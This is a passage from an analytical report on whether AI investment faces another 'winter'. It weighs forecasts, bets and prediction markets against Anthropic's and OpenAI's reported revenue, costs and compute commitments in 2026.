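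In the October update he corrected readers who thought he had said that enthusiasm was already falling. He said that hype lags behind what is really going on and that the bubble would take "a while" to deflate. This made the prediction harder to test, since record enthusiasm would no longer be evidence either way. He had also cited as a sign of stagnation that no AI system could yet solve Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that gives players very little feedback on how they are doing. On 1 November he added a note saying that OpenAI had solved it.

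AI investment fell once in these years. According to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, private investment was roughly a quarter lower in 2023 than in 2021. That is about half the fall that would count as a funding winter. Rising interest rates were hurting start-ups of every kind at the time, and ChatGPT was gaining users quickly, so the drop is weak evidence that investors were disappointed with deep learning.

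An investor who considered the same question in 2019 had allowed for an unclear result like this. He gave a 10% chance that AI would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous. He also offered to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019, and he would have won easily. But he had already given up on Nvidia's shares because they looked too expensive, so he missed most of the profit from being right about the technology.

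### The Metaculus "AI winter index"

Three weeks after Piekniewski's first post, Anthony (2018) posted the question *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts. The index was meant to track whether a winter had arrived, and seventy-nine people forecast what its value would be at the end of 2021. Their combined forecast was -0.632, and Metaculus settled the question in February 2022 with a result of -0.5.

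Without the formula for the index, readers cannot tell whether the minus sign indicates a retreat from AI or the lack of one. The forecast and the result have the same sign and are 0.132 apart, but whether that is close depends on the index's scale, which also comes from the formula. These 79 forecasts therefore cannot support either side.

On another Metaculus question, about total annual investment in AI companies, the central estimates were $168 billion for 2023, $634 billion for 2025 and $1.91 trillion for 2032, all in 2021 dollars. The last two imply growth of about 17% a year. They don't rule out a winter, because each estimate covers only a single year. Investment could halve in 2028 and recover by 2032, and the estimates for 2025 and 2032 could both still be right.

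A fall by half from $634 billion would leave $317 billion, nearly twice the figure for 2023. AI could therefore go through a funding winter, as forecasters define one, and still have more money than it had at the start of the ChatGPT boom.

### A 5% chance by 2030

The post that summarised William Eden's Twitter thread in the spring of 2023 also disagreed with him. Its author, who worked on AI governance, gave a 5% chance that annual global AI investment would fall by at least half by 2030. He chose that measure because he thought a winter must involve a loss of funding, not just a loss of excitement.

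Eden expected a winter because he thought AI systems were too unreliable, would not get much better and would not make much money. He thought the computing power available for AI would probably never grow more than a hundredfold, and that a hundredfold increase would not transform what the systems could do. Analysts had told him that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, and in the search business a 10% improvement counts as a triumph.

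The post's author responded to the first reason by arguing that AI looks less reliable than it is because people pay attention to its newest abilities, which are always the least reliable. As a small example, he cited someone else's test from two years earlier, in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, correctly sorted 10 out of 50 lists of five numbers and none of the 50 lists of ten. When he gave ChatGPT five lists of ten, it sorted them all. He accepted that driving is harder, because it combines many skills and a failure in any one of them can cause a crash. He thought this made a winter slightly more likely.

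He thought Eden's limit on computing power left out other ways to improve a model, such as better algorithms and larger budgets. He also pointed out that AI chips were doubling their performance per dollar about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a threefold cost gap would close in a little over three years and a fivefold gap in just under five, if ordinary search did not get cheaper in the meantime.

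Some of these forecasts can now be checked against OpenAI's 2024 results. OpenAI expected $1 billion of revenue that year and took in about $3.7 billion, so both it and Eden underestimated what people would pay. But Eden still has a case on profit, because OpenAI lost about $5 billion that year. The loss doesn't clearly disprove the post's prediction that ChatGPT and similar products would be profitable within a year or two, since a chatbot can cover its own running costs while its maker loses money on training the next model.

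The 5% forecast cannot be judged until 2030, but it can be compared with the historical rate. The post's author counted two winters in the 67 years between 1956, when the field got its name, and 2023. If winters kept starting at that rate, the chance of one by the end of 2030 would be about 20%. With Haigh's count of a single winter, it would be about 11%. Anyone who says 5% is therefore claiming that conditions have changed. The author's reason was that this boom, unlike the earlier ones, had produced impressive results. However, a base rate drawn from one or two cases is very rough, so a critic cannot have much confidence in the 20% either.

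### The $5,000 to $25,000 bet

In 2025 Remmelt and Marcus bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it didn't and Marcus would pay $25,000 if it did. Marcus is an experienced market trader, not the critic Gary Marcus. Remmelt planned to use any winnings to help communities organise against AI companies.

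They defined a crash as any two of three conditions. Figures from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and from Nvidia show that all three are now far from being met.

| Condition | Recent figure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion | At least $35 billion, annualised, in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million | About $65 billion, annualised, in September 2026 |
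| Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter | $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |

Remmelt has almost certainly lost the bet, though the OpenAI figure is inferred from Todd's estimate that the two companies' combined annualised revenue reached $100 billion by July. Unless Anthropic's revenue fell over the summer, at least $35 billion of that was OpenAI's. At its September pace, Anthropic takes in more than 13 times the bet's full-year threshold every month. Nvidia's data centre revenue would have to fall by 92% to meet the third condition, but the company expects total revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

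The bet's thresholds were so low that bad news hardly affected whether they were met. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. That shortfall is more than 12 times the revenue at which OpenAI would have counted as having crashed under the bet.

At these stakes, Remmelt gains on average if his chance of winning is above 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 25,000), or 16.67%, and Marcus gains if it is below that. Remmelt first put his chances at about a quarter, which made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average (a quarter of $25,000, less three quarters of $5,000). He later lowered his estimate to one in eight, at which he expected to lose $1,250. Marcus gave Remmelt a 4% chance, mostly because fraud or infighting might bring down one of the companies, so he expected to gain $3,800.

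Remmelt lowered his estimate because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving, though he had never thought that likely. In the crash he considered most plausible, investors stopped paying for data centres while most subscribers kept their subscriptions. As one reader of the announcement pointed out, the terms required AI companies' revenue to fall by at least half, which did not match that view.

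Remmelt and Marcus compromised on revenue because it was public and hard to manipulate. Remmelt had wanted to measure investment directly, for example by the amount of venture capital going into AI, but Marcus objected that interest rates, tariffs or a general fall in the market could move such numbers. They also discussed using Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt feared that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price, as homeowners do in a slump until the mortgage forces them to sell.

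Marcus's win will therefore be good evidence that customers kept paying. It will be weak evidence about whether investors will keep funding data centres, which Remmelt doubts and which matters more for a funding winter. He expects a crash by 2029, but the bet ends in 2026.

### Forecasts of progress and revenue

Far more forecasts have been made about AI's progress than about a winter, but they are relevant because several arguments for a winter began by predicting slow progress or weak sales. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and had published his own forecasts, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI's progress and found that almost everybody had been too cautious. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic,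 as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

Some forecasts were far off. In August 2025 Todd guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such advances in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

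Revenue beat the forecasts too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure. Todd expected the leading developers to reach $225 billion by the end of the year, which may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

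Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 with the results and found that the median forecast was close in most cases. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The one serious miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, reviewed Metaculus's record on AI questions, 69 of which had been resolved by then. It cited a 2021 analysis that found weak and inconclusive signs that users had expected faster progress than occurred. A critic in 2021 could have argued from the record that forecasters were too optimistic about AI, while an optimist in 2026 can argue that they were too pessimistic, so neither bias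 is a safe guide to the next five years.

The misses that Todd counts are also less independent than they look. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and many of his own forecasts assumed a pace between the two. The faster trend continued, so a whole set of forecasts came out too low together. If it had stopped, the same people's forecasts would have been too high on nearly every question.

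This record weakens arguments for a winter that rely on AI failing to improve or to find customers. It does much less to weaken Remmelt's view, or the view that spending has outrun even a fast-growing business. Investors who expected $225 billion could be disappointed by a figure that astonished everyone else.

### What betting markets say

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a rough probability of that event. On 10 October 2026, traders on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

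The market had less than 12 weeks to run, so 6% is less reassuring than it seems. If the risk stayed the same from week to week, it would add up to about 24% over a year and more than half over three years. We have no reason to think the risk would stay constant, and the price of a long shot is never exact. Still, someone could accept the 6% and expect a crash by 2029.

Prices like this can also move quickly. AI shares sold off in the weeks that followed. On Kalshi, a rival market, the implied chance that the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, would rise above 8,000 in 2026 fell from 72% on 13 October to 6% by 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Polymarket's traders had predicted the direction of Nvidia's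 shares correctly nearly 79% of the time before they missed the fall in October. In a rising market, a record like that may mean only that the traders kept betting on a rise.

The same autumn, economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School published a much more alarming estimate. They had a language model read about 796,000 articles that The Economist had published over 170 years and score those about financial markets for signs of speculation. They put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash, according to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026). The 97% figure was the highest in a range of estimates from different statistical methods, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). The economists also found that the press often warns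 of bubbles that never burst.

The 97% chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September is compatible with the 6% chance that the bubble would burst by December, and neither figure is a forecast of funding.

### How much a quiet year proves

Yes-or-no forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, which *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* explains. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. If no crash comes by the end of December, Marcus's 4% will score 0.0016 and Remmelt's original 25% will score 0.0625. Both scores would be comfortably better than 0.25, even though Remmelt thought a crash about six times as likely as Marcus did.

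Marcus and Remmelt both thought a year without a crash was the likelier result, so it is only weak evidence for one view over the other. Marcus gave it a 96% chance and Remmelt 75%, a ratio of 1.28, so somebody who began by trusting the two equally should now favour Marcus by odds of 1.28 to 1. It would take about 12 independent bets of this kind, all ending without a crash, to push the odds to 19 to 1. Similarly, if the decade ends without a funding winter, that will favour the 5% forecast for 2030 over a rival forecast of 30% by only 1.36 to 1.

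A crash would be much stronger evidence than another quiet year. If one had come by the end of 2026, it would have favoured Remmelt by 25 to 4, or more than 6 to 1. A single crash would still be consistent with the claim that a winter is unlikely, but it would disprove the claim that a winter is impossible. No number of quiet years can prove that second claim.

Forecasters could learn more by asking narrower questions that resolve sooner. The critics' argument depends on a chain of conditional claims, and each could be its own question, such as how far AI companies would cut spending if lenders demanded much higher interest. AI may soon do some of this forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists "if this, then what?" questions first among the remaining challenges.

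## What company accounts show about revenue and costs

Customers have paid far more for AI than most forecasters expected. Whether that revenue protects the field from another winter depends on how much it costs to supply those customers. Until October 2026, outsiders learned about these costs mostly from leaks. That month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in the prospectus for its public share offering. OpenAI remains private, so information about its finances still comes mostly from leaks.

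These figures support part of the premise that revenue now sustains AI. Anthropic's revenue is far more than the cost of running its models for customers, and it almost covers the company's total spending. OpenAI spends much more than it earns. Both companies have also promised to buy more computing power than their current revenue could pay for.

### How companies annualise revenue

Most figures in the news are for annualised revenue, also called the run rate. A company takes its revenue over a recent period and works out what a whole year at that pace would bring. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its figure.

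Anthropic explains that it calculates run-rate revenue by taking customers' usage charges over the latest 28 days and one month of subscription fees, and scaling both up to a full year. The result was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A year contains about 13 periods of 28 days, so every $1 billion of usage charges in the latest period adds about $13 billion to the run rate.

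A fast-growing company's run rate, which is its latest month's revenue times twelve, is much higher than its revenue over the past year. If revenue grows by 10% a month, the run rate is 60% higher than the total for the past twelve months. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion by the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion. The run rate is also not a forecast, since the next twelve months will bring in that amount if growth stops but almost twice as much if the 10% growth continues.

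The method is most misleading when customers can cut back quickly. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage charges supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many customers have made no long-term commitment. A bank that spends $10 million in October to have AI agents rewrite its old software would add $130 million to Anthropic's run rate, even if it never needs to do so again. Brad Allen's expert-systems company had the same problem in the 1980s, when it mistook a burst of experimental spending for a lasting market.

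Allen's customers left, whereas Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to the prospectus. This counts against that comparison, but a year is a short record. The five largest customers also supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it would matter if a few of them cut back.

### Two ways to count OpenAI's revenue

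In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which found that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of the year. Anthropic accounted for $65 billion of the total and OpenAI for just over $40 billion. Companies with more than $1 billion of revenue rarely double it in a year, but these two together had more than tripled theirs in eight months.

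You and Bye offer two explanations for the growth, with different implications for a winter. It may be a one-off burst that began when coding agents became good enough for regular work in late 2025. A similar burst followed ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open up new kinds of work, in which case revenue will keep rising as long as the models get better. They think revenue would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing AI.

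At the end of September OpenAI appeared to have caught up. Axios reported that its annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion, more than 70% higher than at the start of July (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Nine days later Axios corrected the figure to $50 billion because of a difference in accounting (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their services through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI normally records only its own share of certain sales, which produces a lower revenue figure. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure came from an attempt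 to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method.

The choice of method changes the company's profit margin but not its profit. Suppose the provider keeps $20 and the AI company has $60 of other costs. Under the first method, the company reports $100 of revenue and $80 of costs. Under the second, it reports $80 of revenue and $60 of costs. It earns $20 either way, but its profit margin is 20% under the first method and 25% under the second.

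This change of method, not a loss of sales, very probably caused the $20 billion shortfall that TechCrunch reported in October. But the change makes OpenAI's growth over the summer uncertain. A rise of 70% to almost $70 billion implies a starting figure of about $41 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure. If the starting figure included only OpenAI's own share of sales, growth measured the same way at both dates would be nearer 20%.

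Epoch AI's total also seems to add together revenue figures that the two companies count differently, with Anthropic's method giving the larger figure. The difference is significant because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI had almost $70 billion of annualised revenue at the end of September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four to annualise it, was $68 billion. The two companies therefore had about the same revenue that autumn, although the headline figures put Anthropic well ahead.

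OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini describes. That implies a target of about $62 billion. 박 (2026) writes in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean account of the same report, that both consumers and businesses had increased their spending less than OpenAI expected. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. The news contributed to a fall in AI shares on 4 December.

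Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI alone are weak evidence that demand for AI is falling. Anthropic's run rate grew from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion, a quarter more than Epoch AI's August total on the same mixed basis. Customers seem to have kept increasing their spending, with less of the increase going to OpenAI. That is bad for OpenAI's investors, but it supports the claim that demand for AI as a whole is still growing.

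### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's prospectus originally covered the period to June, and an amendment of 2 November added the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the quarterly figures from the amended filing. The first-quarter results below are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures. Adjusted margins exclude share-based pay and a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

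| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Over the nine months, Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue and about $34.5 billion in operating costs, including research on future models. Revenue therefore covered 96% of those costs, up from about a third in the first half of 2025.

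The figure that attracted the most attention was Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, traces $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do its notes, and the accounts record the increase as a loss. Because most of the loss came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly, it is a poor measure of how the business performed.

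Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Revenue grew by 47%, compared with 144% in the quarter before, while total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for the donation programme. If a long contract would have cost two-thirds as much for the same capacity, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, roughly three times its operating loss.

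In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a favourable reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company is profitable, noting that its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half. But Franzen notes that this was partly due to the timing of customers' payments and Anthropic's own, and Mowshowitz was writing before the third-quarter loss was published. The adjusted figures also make the company look better than they should, because they leave out staff pay in shares, which is a real cost to existing shareholders. Over the nine months, "roughly breaking even" is a more accurate description than "profitable".

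OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures from the company's audited 2025 accounts, which leaked to the press: revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Revenue covered 38% of costs. The company lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.35 in 2024, so its losses grew faster than its sales. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

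Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. It has about $130 billion, which would last nearly three years at that rate, so a sudden failure is unlikely. But its customers do not yet pay enough to cover its costs, and it will need more money from investors if those costs keep growing faster than its revenue.

### Promises to buy computing power

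Developers have to reserve data centres years before they know what customers will spend. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Earlier totals were lower, partly because they covered different things. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, gave $518 billion. The October version gave at least $475 billion for cloud purchases alone and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included.

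A rough calculation shows how much Anthropic has to grow.

1. Taking the first year's $70.7 billion from the $451.6 billion leaves $380.9 billion to pay between October 2027 and the end of 2030.
2. That period lasts three and a quarter years, so the average is about $117 billion a year.
3. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, the bills for computing alone would exceed it by $36 billion a year, before salaries or any other cost.
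4. In the first half of 2026 computing took 55% of revenue. To keep it at that share, revenue would have to average about $213 billion a year.

Growth of a little over 40% a year would be enough for that. Anthropic grew faster than that in the third quarter alone, so the target is plausible, though the company expects its growth to slow. At 30% a year, computing would take roughly 70% of revenue and leave little for anything else. If growth stopped, Anthropic could cover the shortfall for several years with the $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit it had in September and the $81 billion it raised by selling shares in November.

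Customers have made much smaller commitments to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of them can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who sign fixed multi-year contracts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company handles the risk by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If those forecasts are sound, revenue will fall short of the plan about one time in ten. That is a cautious policy, but Anthropic has signed many of its present deals since then, and other developers may plan less cautiously.

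OpenAI has reportedly agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If most of that is still to come and the payments are spread evenly over four years, they will average about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, or 1.3 times its annualised revenue. Even if OpenAI counted revenue the way Anthropic does, its annual commitments would be about twice as large as Anthropic's relative to revenue.

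These contracts affect the chance of a funding winter by making spending harder to cut. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. If demand weakened in 2027, Anthropic would have to keep paying, so data centre builders would feel the effect late.

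The contracts also spread the risk to more companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can treat the $276.2 billion as secure demand and build for it, but Anthropic has to get the money from its customers or investors. If it can't, three much larger companies will have built capacity for a customer that cannot pay. Much of the revenue that cloud companies earn from AI is another AI company's spending, which nullward overlooks in arguing that investment is safe as long as revenue is safe.

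### The revenue gap, step by step

The best-known attempt to compare revenue with spending across the whole industry is *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn started from the sales of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centres and was heading for sales of about $150 billion a year. He doubled this to $300 billion because chips make up only about half the cost of running a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. By this calculation, the industry would need $600 billion of revenue. Even with generous guesses about what the large technology companies were earning from AI, he found that revenue fell about $500 billion short.

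The same steps with 2026 figures give a much larger answer.

1. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or $430 billion a year.
2. Doubling that for the other costs of data centres gives $861 billion.
3. Doubling it again for a 50% margin gives $1.72 trillion.
4. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. That leaves a gap of about $1.5 trillion.

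By this measure the gap has tripled since 2024, even though revenue has grown. The hyperscalers plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, which gives a similar result because it would require $1.4 trillion in revenue at a 50% margin.

The inputs are rough. Nvidia's sales leave out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, but they include networking equipment, so doubling them may count some costs twice. Companies such as Meta also use AI chips to choose which adverts people see, and they report the income as advertising revenue, which the $200 billion excludes.

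The 50% margin is less generous than it looks because it usually has to provide a profit for two companies, the data centre's owner and the developer that rents it. If each keeps 30% of what it charges, customers must pay about twice the original cost, almost exactly what Cahn assumed.

A bigger problem is that the calculation compares the cost of equipment that will last for years with a single year's revenue. Suppose companies keep buying $861 billion of equipment a year and each year's purchases last five years. At a 50% margin, the first year's purchases then have to bring in $344 billion a year. In the second year, two sets of equipment are running and have to bring in $689 billion. The full $1.72 trillion is needed only in the fifth year, when five sets are running.

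So the gap is more a matter of how fast AI companies have to grow than of a present shortfall. The table gives the required growth rate, starting from $200 billion in 2026, for different equipment lives and margins. It leaves out equipment bought before 2026, whose cost also has to be recovered.

| Life of equipment | Revenue needed from the first year's purchases, at a 50% margin | Annual growth needed at a 50% margin | Annual growth needed at a 20% margin |
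|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $574 billion | 105% for 3 years | 75% for 3 years |
| 5 years | $344 billion | 54% for 5 years | 40% for 5 years |
| 6 years | $287 billion | 43% for 6 years | 32% for 6 years |

The life of the equipment matters more than the margin. If it lasts six years, AI companies can grow much more slowly than they did in 2026 and still justify the present rate of building, but if it lasts three, revenue has to double every year until 2029. Buildings and power equipment outlast chips, which supports assuming a longer life, though Gary Marcus points out that chips quickly lose their value to better ones, which supports a shorter one. In every row the first year's requirement is above $200 billion, so at a 50% margin the industry is behind even on the easiest schedule.

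You and Bye consider what would happen if the two leading developers passed $300 billion of combined revenue in 2027 and the models then stopped improving. They think AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry as more customers adopted it. That would nearly meet the requirement of about $1.08 trillion at a 20% margin, but would fall well short of the requirement at 50%. Investors would then have earned less than they had hoped from a very large industry.

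Other estimates differ because they measure different things. The consulting firm Bain calculated in its *Technology Report 2025* that meeting the demand for AI would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year by 2030, which would normally require $2 trillion of annual revenue. It expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure passed $500 billion a year in 2026, four years early, and on Bain's ratio their $700 billion would require $2.8 trillion of annual revenue. Later in 2025, J.P. Morgan analysts estimated that giving investors a 10% return on the AI spending the analysts expected up to 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely.

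All these calculations hold spending fixed, but companies can close the gap by buying less as well as by earning more. If they halved their purchases, the revenue required at a 50% margin would fall to $861 billion, which the industry could reach in five years by growing about 34% a year. But halving purchases would itself be roughly a funding winter. A large gap therefore does not show that AI companies will fail, but if revenue grows too slowly, cutting investment is the most direct remedy.

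### Running models and training them

Defenders of the AI companies reply that these comparisons mix up the cost of running a model for customers with the cost of training the next one, which is an investment in future products.

Anthropic's accounts show that running models for customers can be profitable. According to Kahn, serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose by 1,300%. The cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents. William Eden's worry about the cost of answering queries no longer applies to Anthropic, at least.

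The 15-cent figure may leave out some of the cost of making sales. Anthropic spent another $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, and the cloud providers' cut may be part of that. Adding all of it brings the cost to 34 cents per dollar of revenue, which still leaves two-thirds for other purposes.

Most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to research. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion in the half-year, which is more than the $8.95 billion Franzen gives for all of the company's computing. Kahn's figure probably covers the whole research budget, including salaries. If Franzen's total is right and includes the cost of serving customers, research used about $6.5 billion of computing, or nearly three-quarters of the total.

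Anthropic could therefore make a large profit, on paper, if it stopped training new models. This supports Ng and Fenollosa's view that today's models could sustain businesses without further progress, but it would not prevent a funding winter. If every developer stopped training, demand for new data centres would collapse, even though customers would notice little change.

A company probably could not stop training while its rivals continued, so training is closer to a running cost than to an optional investment. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing soon after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when, according to Mowshowitz, users disliked several of its new models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He adds that some people attribute the slowdown to the season, and neither episode proves that the models were the cause. But if a disappointing release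 can stop a company's growth within months, a company with no new releases could soon start losing customers.

If all developers lost their funding together, as they would in a winter, none of them could pull ahead, so each could cut its research without losing customers to a better model. They would still compete with models that other companies had already given away.

### Price competition

The cheap Chinese models that Marcus says are attracting American customers are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. A company that hosts one needs to recover only the running cost, because someone else paid for the training. If such a model meets a customer's needs, a developer like Anthropic cannot charge that customer much more than the running cost. In December 2026 Amazon released an open model, Ergo, which early users received well.

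The accounts show only limited price pressure so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. A price war on the scale Marcus expects would have a larger effect, and Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut its prices.

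Anthropic now spends $15 of every $100 in sales on serving, which leaves $85 for everything else. It could therefore cut its prices a long way and still cover its serving costs, but it would have much less left for research. If it halved its prices and customers used the same amount, it would take in $50, still spend $15, and keep $35. To get back to $85, it would need customers to use 2.4 times as much, or 5.7 times as much after a 70% price cut.

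| Price cut | Revenue from the same usage | Left after serving costs | Usage needed to restore $85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $85 | Same as before |
| 50% | $50 | $35 | 2.4 times |
| 70% | $30 | $15 | 5.7 times |

Increases of that size are possible. Anthropic's existing customers raised their spending about ninefold in a year, and agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chatbot. Serving costs may also keep falling. If they halved along with prices, usage would only have to double. But usage has to grow quickly, because Anthropic's payments for computing rise on a fixed schedule whatever it charges.

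Cheap open models harm developers more than data centre owners, because a customer who moves from Claude to a free model of similar size still needs about as many chips. A price war could therefore ruin a developer without reducing demand for serving capacity, and might even increase it. The larger threat to investment is the loss of research spending. Research uses most of Anthropic's computing, and the company now funds it largely from its margins. If competition removed those margins, the money for training would have to come from investors again.

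## What usage data, surveys and trials show about adoption

Advocates think AI use has spread too far to reverse, while critics expect companies to drop it when their budgets tighten. Company accounts record what customers have paid for AI, but not how easily those customers could stop paying.

Use of a technology is broad if many people or companies use it at all, deep if they use it for much of their work, and hard to give up if stopping would set them back. DEC was the only company that used XCON, but it relied on its expert systems enough to keep 59 people maintaining them. Someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe once a week adds to the breadth of AI use but would lose little by stopping.

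### Users and subscribers

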